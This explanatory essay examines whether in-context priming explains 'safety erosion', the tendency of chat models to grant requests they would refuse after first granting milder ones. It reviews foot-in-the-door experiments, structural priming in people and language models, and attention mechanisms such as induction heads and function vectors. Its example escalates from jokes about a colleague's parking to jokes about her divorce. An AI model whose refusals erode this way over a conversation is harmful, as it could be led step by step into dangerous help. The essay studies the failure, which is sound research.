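# Does in-context priming explain why prior compliance makes later compliance more likely?

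## What needs explaining, and what are the candidate explanations?

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often seem more willing to grant a request after granting a milder one. Suppose a user asks for five jokes about a colleague's terrible parking to read out at her leaving party, and the model writes them. The user then asks for five more about the colleague's divorce. The model writes those too, although it would have refused that request if it had come first.

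The same pattern becomes a safety problem when the later request is for something dangerous and not merely unkind. Safety erosion is a decline, over the turns of a conversation, in a model's readiness to refuse what it would refuse at the start (a turn is one message, from the user or from the model). The first answer may have helped cause the second, and could have done so in more than one way, or it may have had no effect. One possible explanation comes from the psychology of language. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, which psychologists call structural priming. Perhaps an answer that grants a request raises the probability of another such answer in a similarly mechanical way.

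### What the model has to go on

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. Everything the model reads before it writes is its context. In a chat, the context usually opens with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company running the product. All the turns so far follow, with markers to show which are the user's and which are the model's.

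The computation also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These do not change during a conversation, so writing the parking jokes does not train the model. The first answer can affect the second only through the context. When the request for divorce jokes arrives, the model processes its earlier reply as text, along with everything else in the conversation. (In practice the software stores intermediate results to save time, but those results depend on the same text.) If someone deleted the first exchange, the model would process the second request as the start of a conversation.

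Researchers use the word "compliance" for two different things. Request compliance, or compliance for short, means doing what the user asks. Some papers also use the word for obeying a standing rule, such as a regulation in the system prompt, which is more clearly called "rule-keeping". One can rise while the other falls. If the system prompt forbids jokes about people's private lives, a model that writes the divorce jokes complies with the user and breaks the rule. A report that "compliance" rose over a conversation could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on which one the researchers measured.

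### The foot-in-the-door effect

Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since 1966, when Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what they named the foot-in-the-door effect. In one, they telephoned housewives and asked whether a group of men could come into their homes to list and classify all the household products. About 22% of the women who had not been contacted before agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about their soap several days earlier. To test whether familiarity with the caller explained the difference, Freedman and Fraser added two more groups. About 33% agreed among women who had earlier consented to answer questions that the caller then never asked, and about 28% among women who had only heard that the organisation existed. Neither figure was significantly higher than the control group's, so contact alone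 did not account for the rise.

In the other experiment, householders were asked to put a large billboard urging careful driving in their front yard. Only 16.7% of those asked directly agreed. Two weeks before the same request, other householders had received an easier one, either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about safe driving or keeping California beautiful. A different person, with no apparent link to the first, then asked about the billboard. Of those first asked to display a small sign about driving, 76% agreed. In the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed, whether the two requests shared a topic, a type of task, or neither. Similarity helped only when topic and task both matched, and a good part of the effect occurred without it. These figures are rough because each group had only 19 to 25 people.

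Freedman and Fraser proposed that agreeing to a small favour changes how people see themselves. Daryl Bem later developed this idea into self-perception theory. He claimed that people often learn about their own attitudes much as an outsider would, by looking at what they do and asking why they did it. A woman who has answered a stranger's questions without being paid or pressed may conclude that she is the kind of person who helps with such things. She may then agree to a larger request because it fits how she sees herself.

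If this is right, an obvious outside reason for the first favour should spoil the effect. Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir tested this in 1979 by asking people for a 25-minute interview. Among people who had received no earlier request, 45% agreed, compared with 64.3% of those who had already given a five-minute interview unpaid and 33.3% of those who had been paid $1.50 for it. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, also measured how people saw themselves. Participants paid a dollar to sign a petition on homelessness were less likely to see themselves as altruistic than those who signed unpaid, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a food drive.

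Self-perception should also work in reverse, so that refusing once makes refusing again more likely. *To comply or not comply* (1975) tested both directions in a field experiment by telephone. Some people were first asked to answer eight questions, which nearly anyone would agree to, and others to answer fifty, which nearly anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer thirty. Agreement was 51.9% after the small request and 21.9% after the large one, compared with 33.3% among people who had received no earlier request. The first two groups had about thirty people each, so the increase from 33.3% to 51.9% amounts to five or six people. An earlier refusal also does not always make a later one more likely. In another 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues first asked people for two years of weekly work with juvenile offenders, which they declined, and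 then for a single trip to the zoo. Half agreed to the trip, compared with 17% of people asked only about the trip.

The more direct evidence gives self-perception theory less support. Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured self-image and later compliance in the same people. Doing a small favour raised both on average, but those who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely than the control group to grant the next request. Dolinski (2009) raised a simpler problem. In the days between the two test requests, people receive many other requests, granting some and refusing others. It is hard to see why a short survey about soap should shape their self-image when all of these do not. Dolinski suggested that people draw the inference about themselves later, when a demanding request makes them stop and think back to what they did last time.

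Reviews have found a real effect, though a much smaller one than the billboard experiment would suggest. The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* put it at a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. That corresponds to a gap of about 17 percentage points between two equal groups when half of all the people asked say yes; the largest gap in the billboard experiment was 59 points. The effect appeared only for prosocial topics, such as charity, and depended on whether the first request came with an incentive but not on the time between the two requests. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, concluded that no single process was responsible and identified six that a first request can trigger, including self-perception, commitment and reactance (resistance to feeling pushed). On this view, the outcome depends on which processes a given procedure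 triggers. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, which closely repeated Freedman and Fraser's procedure, found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

### Why the human explanation does not simply transfer

Self-perception theory offers an explanation of how the foot-in-the-door effect lasts in people, but that question does not arise for a chat model. The billboard result was striking because the effect outlasted a two-week gap and a change of requester. Something in the householder had to persist in the meantime, and the theory proposes that it was a changed self-image. Nothing goes on in a chat model between turns, and a new conversation starts without the old one unless some software copies text across. Within a conversation, the model's earlier act is still in the context, word for word, so no changed self-image is needed to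 preserve its influence.

The conditions also differ, since in a chat the same user asks again within seconds. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had the larger request come either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or a different one. When the same person asked again immediately, the combination most like a chat, people agreed less often than the control group. In the other three combinations, they agreed more often. Other experiments have found increased agreement within one encounter, but this result still makes the human findings a poor basis for predicting what a model will do. The requests differ too, because the human effect seems to need a good cause, while the requests of most concern in a model are those it ought to refuse.

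One experiment on people comes closer to the idea of priming. In 2013 Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues had a woman approach men in the street and ask them to take home a 45-item questionnaire about food. When she asked directly, 30% agreed. When she first asked eight short questions about odd jobs, to which nearly everyone would answer "no", 60% agreed. When she first asked eight questions that nearly everyone would answer "yes", over 83% agreed. The men had done the same small favour in both cases, so the additional rise may come from the repeated "yes" itself, which would make another "yes" easier to produce. But no group gave neutral answers, and repeated "no" answers may instead have held compliance down.

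A model trained on human writing might reproduce human habits, including the tendency of people in dialogues to say yes again once they have said it. That would still not explain which feature of the earlier text produces the later answer.

### Three accounts and a null hypothesis

In-context priming, as a candidate explanation, means that an earlier answer makes a similar answer more likely because the two resemble each other, whatever the earlier answer may imply about the user, the rules or the model's character. The definition has to be this narrow because any effect of an earlier reply works by changing the probability of what follows, so a broader definition would cover every explanation. For example, the parking jokes came as a cheerful opening and a numbered list, which makes another cheerful opening and numbered list more probable, and a reply that starts that way is already granting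 the request.

The priming account predicts that form should matter even when meaning stays the same. For example, the model's first reply could contain the same five parking jokes in two versions of a conversation, as a numbered list after the word "Sure" in one and as a paragraph with no such opening in the other. The version that looks more like the coming answer should make that answer more likely. The user has received the same favour in both versions and has the same grounds for expecting another, so that expectation would not explain the difference.

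Persona drift is a movement of the model away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. Language models can continue text in many voices, and developers train chat models to keep to the voice of a helpful and fairly careful assistant. A run of jokes at a colleague's expense might pull the model towards the voice of an office wit, who would joke about more than the colleague's parking. This resembles self-perception, except that the "self" lasts only as long as the text that evokes it. If the character has changed, the change should also appear in replies unrelated to the jokes. For example, if the user next asks for advice about a quarrel with a neighbour, the model should give a more flippant answer than it would have given at the start, even though no earlier reply resembles that answer and nobody has invited flippancy about neighbours.

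On the instruction-following account, the model treats the conversation as evidence of what the user wants and what is permitted. The first exchange indicates that the occasion is a roast, that the user likes sharp humour, and that jokes about this colleague have so far been acceptable. Inferring from this that jokes about her divorce are acceptable too may be poor reasoning, but a human comedy writer might do the same. If this account is right, new information about permission should undo the effect. For example, if the user mentions that the colleague agreed only to jokes about her parking, refusals should return. An effect based only on resemblance to the earlier reply should largely survive that remark, because the reply would still be in the context.

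All three accounts assume carry-over, a causal influence of the model's earlier answer on its later one. The null hypothesis is that there is no carry-over, and that the two answers agree because of a common cause, some feature shared by both requests. Both requests in the example are for party jokes about the same person, and a model that is lenient about party jokes will tend to grant both. The claim that the model would have refused the second request at the start is only a guess until someone tries that request in a fresh conversation. Even a refusal there would not show that the earlier answer made the difference, because the original conversation also contains an earlier question, which may have set a playful tone by itself.

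Let A be the request for parking jokes and B the request for divorce jokes. Users notice that P(model grants B | A asked and granted) is higher than P(model grants B | B asked first). Carry-over instead concerns the difference between P(model grants B | A asked and granted) and P(model grants B | A asked and refused), with the wording of both requests held constant. Under the null hypothesis these last two probabilities are equal, so replacing the parking jokes with a polite refusal and changing nothing else in the conversation would leave the model just as likely to write the divorce jokes.

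## What is structural priming, and do language models show it?

English often has two ways to describe the same event. "The man is reading a story to the boy" has a prepositional-object structure, in which a preposition introduces the boy. "The man is reading the boy a story" has a double-object structure, with the two objects side by side. In structural priming, people who have just said or heard one of these structures are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even when that sentence is about something else and shares no nouns or verbs with the earlier one. The priming account of compliance proposes that something similar happens with whole answers.

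### The effect in people

Kathryn Bock published the standard demonstration in 1986. Pickering and Ferreira (2008), in *Structural Priming*, describe how she presented it as a memory task in which participants repeated a sentence and then described an unrelated picture. The sentence might be "A rock climber sold some cocaine to an undercover agent", or its double-object version, "A rock climber sold an undercover agent some cocaine". When the picture showed a man reading to a boy, participants tended to use the structure they had just repeated. The same happened with active and passive sentences. Researchers call the earlier sentence the prime and the later one, where they measure the effect, the target.

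The disguise in Bock's experiment ruled out the simpler explanation that people repeat a structure to make their answer fit a question. In 1982, Levelt and Kelter had asked Dutch shopkeepers either "At what time does your shop close?" or "What time does your shop close?", and those who heard "at" tended to use it in their replies. But they may only have been cooperating by matching their answer to the question. In Bock's experiment, the sentence was unrelated to the picture, and nobody had asked a question. A conversation with a chat model is more like the shopkeeper study, since the second request usually follows on from the first. A resemblance between two of the model's answers is therefore weaker evidence of priming than a resemblance between two sentences in Bock's experiment.

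In people, the structure itself seems to carry over from one sentence to the next, not just small words such as "to". Bock tested in 1989 whether speakers repeat a structure only because having said "to" makes it easier to say again. Some primes used "for" instead, such as "The secretary was baking a cake for her boss", and were followed by pictures that called for "to". These primes worked as well as primes containing "to". Pickering and Ferreira also report priming between a bilingual speaker's languages, where the two sentences may have no words in common.

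*A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production* (Mahowald, James and colleagues, 2016) pooled 73 articles with more than 5,000 participants. It reported the effect as an odds ratio, where the odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If people use the passive 34% of the time after a passive prime and 20% of the time after an active one, the odds are 0.52 and 0.25, and the ratio is about 2.1. The pooled ratio was 1.67 when prime and target shared no important words and 3.26 when they shared some. At these ratios, a structure that people would otherwise use half the time would rise to 63% without shared important words and 77% with them. One that they would otherwise use 10% of the time would rise to about 16% and 27%.

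Mahowald and colleagues also looked for signs of selective reporting. They found no evidence of major p-hacking (trying out analyses until one gives a significant result) among studies of whether a structure primes at all, and estimated that these studies had an 82% chance of detecting a real effect. For studies of what makes priming stronger or weaker, the estimate was only 53%, so single findings of that kind are less reliable. Children show priming too. Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd (2024), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children*, combined 37 studies and found that a structure children would otherwise use 50% of the time would rise to 81% after a prime.

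Several features of priming matter for the comparison with compliance. Priming is stronger when the prime and the target have the same verb, which psychologists call the lexical boost. It builds up as people meet a structure repeatedly. It is also stronger when the prime is unusual, which is called the inverse frequency effect. For example, "give" appears more often in the double-object structure, so "The doctor gave a book to the judge" is less expected and primes more strongly.

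The fourth regularity, decay with distance, is less clear. Branigan, Pickering and Cleland found in 1999 that a single intervening sentence removed priming when people completed sentences in writing. Bock and Griffin had people describe pictures aloud and still found priming after ten intervening sentences. Chang (2025) reports in *Syntactic Priming* that priming between different verbs persists while the extra boost from a repeated verb fades quickly, which may explain part of the disagreement.

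### Residual activation and implicit learning

Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, weighed two possible mechanisms. One is residual activation. Producing a sentence activates a mental representation of its structure, and some of that activation briefly remains, which makes the same structure easier to select again.

The other is implicit learning, which means learning without being aware of it. In 2006, Chang, Dell and Bock implemented this idea in a computer model that acquired sentence structures by predicting its input and adjusting itself in proportion to its errors. They left this learning on while the model processed a prime, and the resulting small adjustments were enough to produce priming. On this view, adults never stop learning their language, and priming is a side effect of this learning.

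If priming comes from residual activation, it should fade once the speaker has used other structures, and its strength should not depend on how unusual the prime was. If it comes from learning from errors, it should last, and it should be stronger after an unexpected structure, which produces a larger error and so a larger adjustment. The persistence over ten sentences and the inverse frequency effect therefore both favour learning. So does the finding that amnesic patients showed priming despite poor conscious memory of the prime sentences. The lexical boost fades quickly, which looks more like activation in short-term memory, and many psychologists accept that both mechanisms operate.

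Neither account applies literally to a chat model. Its weights are fixed, so it cannot learn from a prime as Chang's model did, and nothing in its context fades by itself. If a more distant prime has less influence, that must be due to how the model uses distant text. If a more surprising prime has more influence, some computation over the context must have the same effect as learning from an error.

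### Why social priming is a different matter

Psychologists also use "priming" for a much less reliable set of claims that a few words on a theme change how people behave afterwards. In the best-known experiment, from 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". These students then walked down a corridor more slowly than students whose sentences had contained neutral words.

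Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with more participants, timed the walk with infrared sensors, and found no difference. In a second experiment, the effect appeared only in sessions run by people they had led to expect slow walking. Another well-known study, from 1998, found that people scored about 13 percentage points higher on trivia questions after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. When 23 laboratories repeated it with nearly 4,500 participants, the difference was 0.14 percentage points.

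Some papers on AI cite social priming to support the idea that earlier text primes a model's behaviour. Social priming experiments have replicated badly, so they offer little support. Structural priming is much better established, but it concerns the form of sentences. A closer parallel to compliance would be a word or two on a theme changing what people decide to do, and no reliable human result shows this.

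### Measuring priming in a language model

With a language model, researchers can read off the probability of a target sentence directly. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, defined the priming effect (PE) as a difference between two log probabilities:

PE = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

The target sentence "The guest threw the pot to the lady" has the prepositional-object structure. A matching prime is "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker", and the non-matching version is "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". The researchers put each prime in turn before the target, separated by a full stop, and add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the target's tokens. Any particular sentence is very improbable, on the order of one in 10¹⁸ in these experiments. If, for example, the target had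 a probability of 3 in 10¹⁸ after the matching prime and 2 in 10¹⁸ after the other, the priming effect would be log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41 in natural logarithms. A positive value means that the matching prime made the target more probable, and zero means that the prime's structure made no difference.

The target is the same in both terms, so its own plausibility cancels out. The two primes also contain the same content words and describe the same event. That leaves the effect of the prime's structure, apart from minor differences such as an extra preposition. A test of compliance is harder to control this closely, because granting a request and refusing it produce answers that differ in much more than structure.

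Sinclair and colleagues built a collection of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs by filling sentence templates with common words. In the basic set, the prime and target shared no nouns or verbs, and had none that people associate with those in the other sentence. They also used different articles ("a" in one, "the" in the other), and the prepositional-object pairs used different prepositions ("to" and "for"). Each target appeared with ten different primes so that no single unusual prime could dominate the result.

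They then tested several families of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Most showed some priming for most structures, but only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, showed it clearly for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime gave the target a higher probability than the non-matching prime did in 81.0% of cases for passive targets, 72.1% for double-object targets, 65.4% for prepositional-object targets, and 60.5% for active targets. Without priming, each figure would be about 50%, so the effect is real but inconsistent.

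Some of the other models had a bias that could be mistaken for priming. In the smallest version of DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained further on online conversations, passive primes made both passive and active targets more probable than active primes did. Anyone who measured only the passive targets would have reported strong priming. The equivalent check for compliance is whether earlier refusals make later refusals more likely. If earlier compliance and earlier refusals both make later compliance more likely, something other than resemblance is contributing.

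Priming also depends on training. Sinclair and colleagues first tested two models of an older design, trained on sentences in shuffled order, and found no notable effect. In ordinary text, neighbouring sentences often share a structure, partly because human writers are subject to priming themselves, but a model trained on shuffled sentences cannot learn this pattern.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

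GPT-2 Large reproduced several patterns seen in human priming. Priming was stronger when the two sentences had related nouns or verbs, and much stronger when they shared words. It also rose steadily as the number of matching primes went from one to five. But Sinclair and colleagues always compared the matching primes with a single non-matching one, so some of this increase may come from the model seeing more text in the general style of the target, whatever its structure.

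To test recency, they placed the prime at different positions in a four-sentence context and filled the other positions with short sentences such as "you might come". The effect was largest when the prime came immediately before the target. With three sentences in between, the effect dropped sharply for prepositional-object and double-object targets but remained fairly high for active and passive ones.

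Other results were less like the human ones. Repeating only the function words, such as "the" and "to", boosted priming more than any other kind of overlap for active and double-object targets. Bock's experiment with "to" and "for" showed that these words make little difference in people. Nonsensical primes such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" prime people about as well as sensible ones. In GPT-2 Large, they reduced the effect for passive and double-object targets and made it negative for the other two structures. The model's priming seems to depend more than human priming on the particular words and on whether they make sense together.

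Repeated wording also has by far the largest effect. When prime and target were the same sentence, the priming effect reached 10.1 for the double-object structure. In natural logarithms, an effect of that size multiplies the sentence's probability by about 24,000. If compliance works similarly, an earlier reply should influence the model mostly through phrases the model can reuse, such as "Sure, here are five", and much less through the fact that it granted a request.

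Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, looked at where in the target sentence the priming effect arises. The effect is a sum over tokens, so they could calculate each token's contribution. The targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" share their first four words. If a double-object prime makes "The girl gave the" more probable, it does so for both targets, which raises the apparent priming of the double-object target and lowers that of the other by the same amount. The effect can reflect a match between prime and target only from the fifth word, "ball" or "boy", where the structures diverge.

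They tested GPT-2 Large alongside newer models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. In each model, at most 38% of the sentence sets showed priming in both directions. Priming in the newer models was more lopsided than in GPT-2 Large and favoured the double-object structure, whereas people tend to show more priming with the prepositional one. Priming was most consistent at the word that opens the second part of the structure ("to" in the prepositional version, "the" in the double-object one). When prime and target shared nouns, the probability rose only at those nouns, as simple copying would predict. A shared verb had a broader effect, since it also raised the probability of the right kind of noun in the right place.

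This matters for measuring compliance because compliant replies and refusals may also begin with the same words. If an earlier answer makes a polite opening more likely, and that opening could lead to either, the conversation has influenced the reply's style but not yet the decision whether to comply.

All these experiments measure the probability of sentences that the researchers had written. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) had models write their own. They gave early-2023 versions of ChatGPT a fragment to complete, such as "The racing driver gave the torn overall", which invites a continuation like "to his mechanic". They then gave it a second fragment that allowed either structure, such as "The patient showed". ChatGPT used the prepositional-object structure in 71% of the second sentences after using it in the first, compared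 with 58% after using the double-object structure. For Vicuna, an open chat model, the figures were 81% and 51%. Both models showed a stronger effect when the two fragments had the same verb.

These percentages correspond to odds ratios of roughly 1.8 for ChatGPT and 4.1 for Vicuna. ChatGPT's ratio is close to the human average without shared words, and Vicuna's is above the human average with shared words. This experiment is the most like a chat of all these experiments, because the prime includes the model's own earlier output. But the researchers' fragments largely determined which structure the model used first, so the result does not separate the influence of the model's words from the influence of the researchers' words. The same problem arises whenever a model's answer follows closely from the user's question.

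### Does a surprising prime count for more?

The inverse frequency effect has drawn particular attention because it might reveal something about in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) treated a prime as one such example. They reasoned that if unexpected primes have more influence, the model must be computing something like an error signal as it processes them.

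They first measured each model's verb bias for 22 verbs, which is the share of probability the model gives to the prepositional version of a sentence when the only alternative is the double-object version. They then examined how the prime verb's bias affected the target. Under the inverse frequency effect, a double-object prime should push the model further towards double objects when the prime's verb usually takes the prepositional structure. A prepositional prime with the same verb should have less effect than usual, because the model already gives that structure a high probability.

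All three sizes of GPT-2 showed ordinary priming but no inverse frequency effect. The Llama 2 results were in the predicted direction, though not reliably in every condition. The clearest result came from a version of GPT-3, the largest model in the study, on sentences with a pronoun as the recipient. The fitted share of prepositional targets was about 18 percentage points higher after a prepositional prime than after a double-object one. Moving from one extreme of verb bias to the other would change that share by about 8 points. Even in this model, the prime's structure mattered more than how surprising it was. Without pronouns, the change with verb bias was not statistically reliable.

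Jumelet and colleagues used a different analysis and also found an inverse frequency effect, with less probable primes having larger effects across their set of models. But they suggested that the effect could come from the training text. People repeat unusual structures more than common ones, and a model trained on their writing could learn this pattern like any other regularity of English, so the effect would not have to come from learning from errors. Zhou and colleagues' argument assumes that only an error-driven process can produce the effect, an assumption they took from research on people.

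More recently, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tested priming by changing the hidden states of three Llama models. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer, or stage of processing. They gave the model a series of sentences with the same verb and structure, recorded the hidden state at the last verb, and averaged the result over ten such series. They then added this average to the hidden state at the verb of a target sentence with no prime before it. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this reproduced ordinary priming in the middle and later layers. Vectors from prepositional primes made prepositional targets more probable for every verb, and vectors from double-object primes did the opposite.

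The added vectors did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Primes whose verbs usually took the prepositional structure pushed the model further towards that structure, when they should have pushed it less. Zhou and colleagues compare the vector to residual activation and suggest that sensitivity to surprise needs a further computation that resembles an update to the model. However, they took vectors only from the verb, and the relevant information may appear later in the sentence. How a transformer produces either component is a separate question that involves attention heads, which are parts of the network that can copy earlier patterns.

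Most of this work tested models that are now old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Cai and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT from its first months. Even the 2026 experiment used fairly small open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. These studies show that transformer language models can exhibit structural priming, but they did not measure it in the strongest current assistants. Extrapolating to those assistants is risky because model size did not have a consistent effect. Larger models showed a clearer inverse frequency effect, but the priming effect did not grow with size among the models that Sinclair and colleagues tested.

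### What priming predicts for compliance

Choosing whether to comply differs from choosing a sentence structure. The two versions of the sentence about the man and the boy mean nearly the same thing, and little depends on which one a speaker picks. Granting a request differs from refusing it in meaning and consequences, and developers train chat models specifically to choose correctly between the two. The idea that compliance carries over the way sentence structure does is therefore a hypothesis, though it makes predictions that researchers can check.

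| Factor | Finding on structural priming | Prediction for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Shared words strengthen the effect; in models, this includes small function words | An earlier answer should matter more when the next one could reuse its opening, phrasing and layout |
| Recency | In GPT-2 Large, the effect is largest directly after the prime | Unrelated turns between the two requests should weaken the influence of the first answer |
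| Number of primes | In GPT-2 Large, the effect grows from one prime to five | Compliance should rise with each similar request that the model has already granted |
| Rarity | Unexpected primes have more influence in people and in some models | Granting a request that the model usually refuses should matter more than granting a routine one |

Priming predicts that compliance rises with the number and recency of granted requests, but the instruction-following account could explain this too. Several granted requests are better evidence of what the user wants than one, and more recent requests are better evidence of what the user wants now. The prediction about similarity better separates priming from its rivals, provided that researchers vary only the form of the earlier answer.

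The prediction that rarer primes have stronger effects fits poorly with the usual picture of a user who starts with small requests and works up. A model would write jokes about a colleague's parking almost every time, so that answer is unsurprising and should be a weak prime for jokes about her divorce. Starting the conversation with an answer that the model would normally refuse to give should have a stronger effect. But such an answer is also strong evidence that the usual limits do not apply, so a stronger effect would not show that priming was the cause.

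Structural priming of the ordinary human size could lead a model to grant a request that it otherwise grants about half the time, but it could not by itself turn a reliable refusal into reliable compliance. That would need either the much stronger influence of repeated wording or a different explanation. Suppose a model grants a certain request 1% of the time when it comes first. If one earlier answer multiplied the odds by 1.67, the human average for priming without shared words, the rate would rise to about 1.7%. With the human ratio for shared words, 3.26, it would rise to about 3.2%. Five earlier answers would raise it to roughly 12% if each multiplied the odds by 1.67, though the effects might not combine that way.

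## How does a transformer carry an earlier pattern into its next answer?

An earlier reply can influence the next one only through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Some attention mechanisms copy earlier text, and others identify a task from examples. The priming account may need both, since two replies can both comply while sharing almost no words.

### Attention

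A transformer processes text in layers, each of which updates the hidden state of every token. Within a layer, attention heads draw on other tokens, while the rest of the layer works on each token separately. From each token's hidden state, a head computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and gives the closest matches the most weight. It then averages the value vectors using these weights, and the model adds the result to the current token's hidden state. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

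Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. QKᵀ contains a matching score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A token "attends" to another when it gives that token a large weight. Training determines what each head responds to. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024.

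### Induction heads

Suppose an earlier reply contains the words "here are five", and the model has just written "here" again. An induction head raises the probability that "are" comes next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the token immediately before and adds a record of it to the hidden state. The hidden state of the first "are" now indicates that "here" came before it.
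2. At the second "here", the induction head's query matches the keys of tokens that followed an earlier "here". The first "are" therefore gets most of the weight.
3. The value vector from that "are" raises the probability of "are" as the next token.

Once the model has written "are", the same steps favour "five". These steps work even when the words make no sense together, so researchers can use random text to find these heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second copy, they measured the share of a head's attention that went to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average of these shares is the head's induction score. Knowing English doesn't help predict random tokens, so a high score indicates copying.

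Copying depends on more than one or two heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that switching off the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of their improvement on repeated text, depending on the model. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a more concentrated mechanism. In its tests, switching off more than three heads effectively disabled pattern recognition, although models could partly compensate when the repetition was one of meaning.

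In a chat, the same marker comes before each of the model's replies. If "Sure" followed the marker the first time, induction heads should make "Sure" more likely when the model is about to begin its second reply. After a refusal, they should make "I'm sorry" more likely instead. This is an inference from how the heads treat other repeated text, but it would explain how a stock opening could carry over from one reply to the next.

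### What copying cannot carry

A reply can begin with a copied opening and still refuse the request. Copying also fails when the second answer needs different words. Suppose the user gets the parking jokes and then asks for a mocking email to the colleague's former husband. A reply that grants this might begin with "Subject:", which has not appeared in the conversation, so an induction head cannot copy it.

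Some attention heads copy meaning, which explains a little of how an earlier pattern carries into the next answer. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token heads, which copy word for word, from concept heads, which copy the meaning of a word or name. With 32 token heads switched off, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama 3 8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression. Switching off concept heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but left word-for-word copying intact.

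Concept heads still carry particular content. Feucht and colleagues took the output of these heads as Llama 2 translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it as the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Heads like these could carry the colleague or her parking from one answer into the next. Granting a request is more like translating than like the word "child", because the model does it to whatever the user supplies.

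### Function vectors

A function vector is a compact internal summary of a task that the model has picked up from examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from tasks like giving the opposite of a word. They first gave the model lists of correct pairs, such as "hot" with "cold", followed by a new word, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Next they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct lists. A head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

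effect = P(right answer | shuffled list, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled list)

Only a few heads had much effect. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues chose the ten heads with the strongest effect across all tasks. For each task, they added up these heads' average outputs to get the task's function vector.

They then added the vector to the model's hidden state about a third of the way through its layers, while the model processed a single word with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

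The heads behind function vectors seem to matter more than induction heads when a model learns a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt switched off each kind in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Both kinds seemed to matter until they accounted for the partial overlap between the two sets. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads on, switching off induction heads did no more harm than switching off random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Switching off function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were left on. Some function-vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, so the two mechanisms may be related.

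Function vectors could carry compliance from one answer to the next even when the answers share no wording. Each earlier exchange would serve as an example, with the request as input and the helpful answer as output, and the model would extract the common task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors appear mainly at the colon just before an answer. In a chat, the marker that opens the model's turn is in the same place.

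But going from opposites to compliance is a large step. These experiments used simple tasks, mostly mapping one word to another, and the model had no reason to refuse any of them. A chat model also doesn't need examples to learn that it should answer requests. The examples would have to teach it which requests to answer, which is harder to summarise than "give the opposite". Researchers have found directions in hidden states associated with harmfulness and refusal, but it would take a separate experiment to show that an earlier answer shifts the model's hidden states along them.

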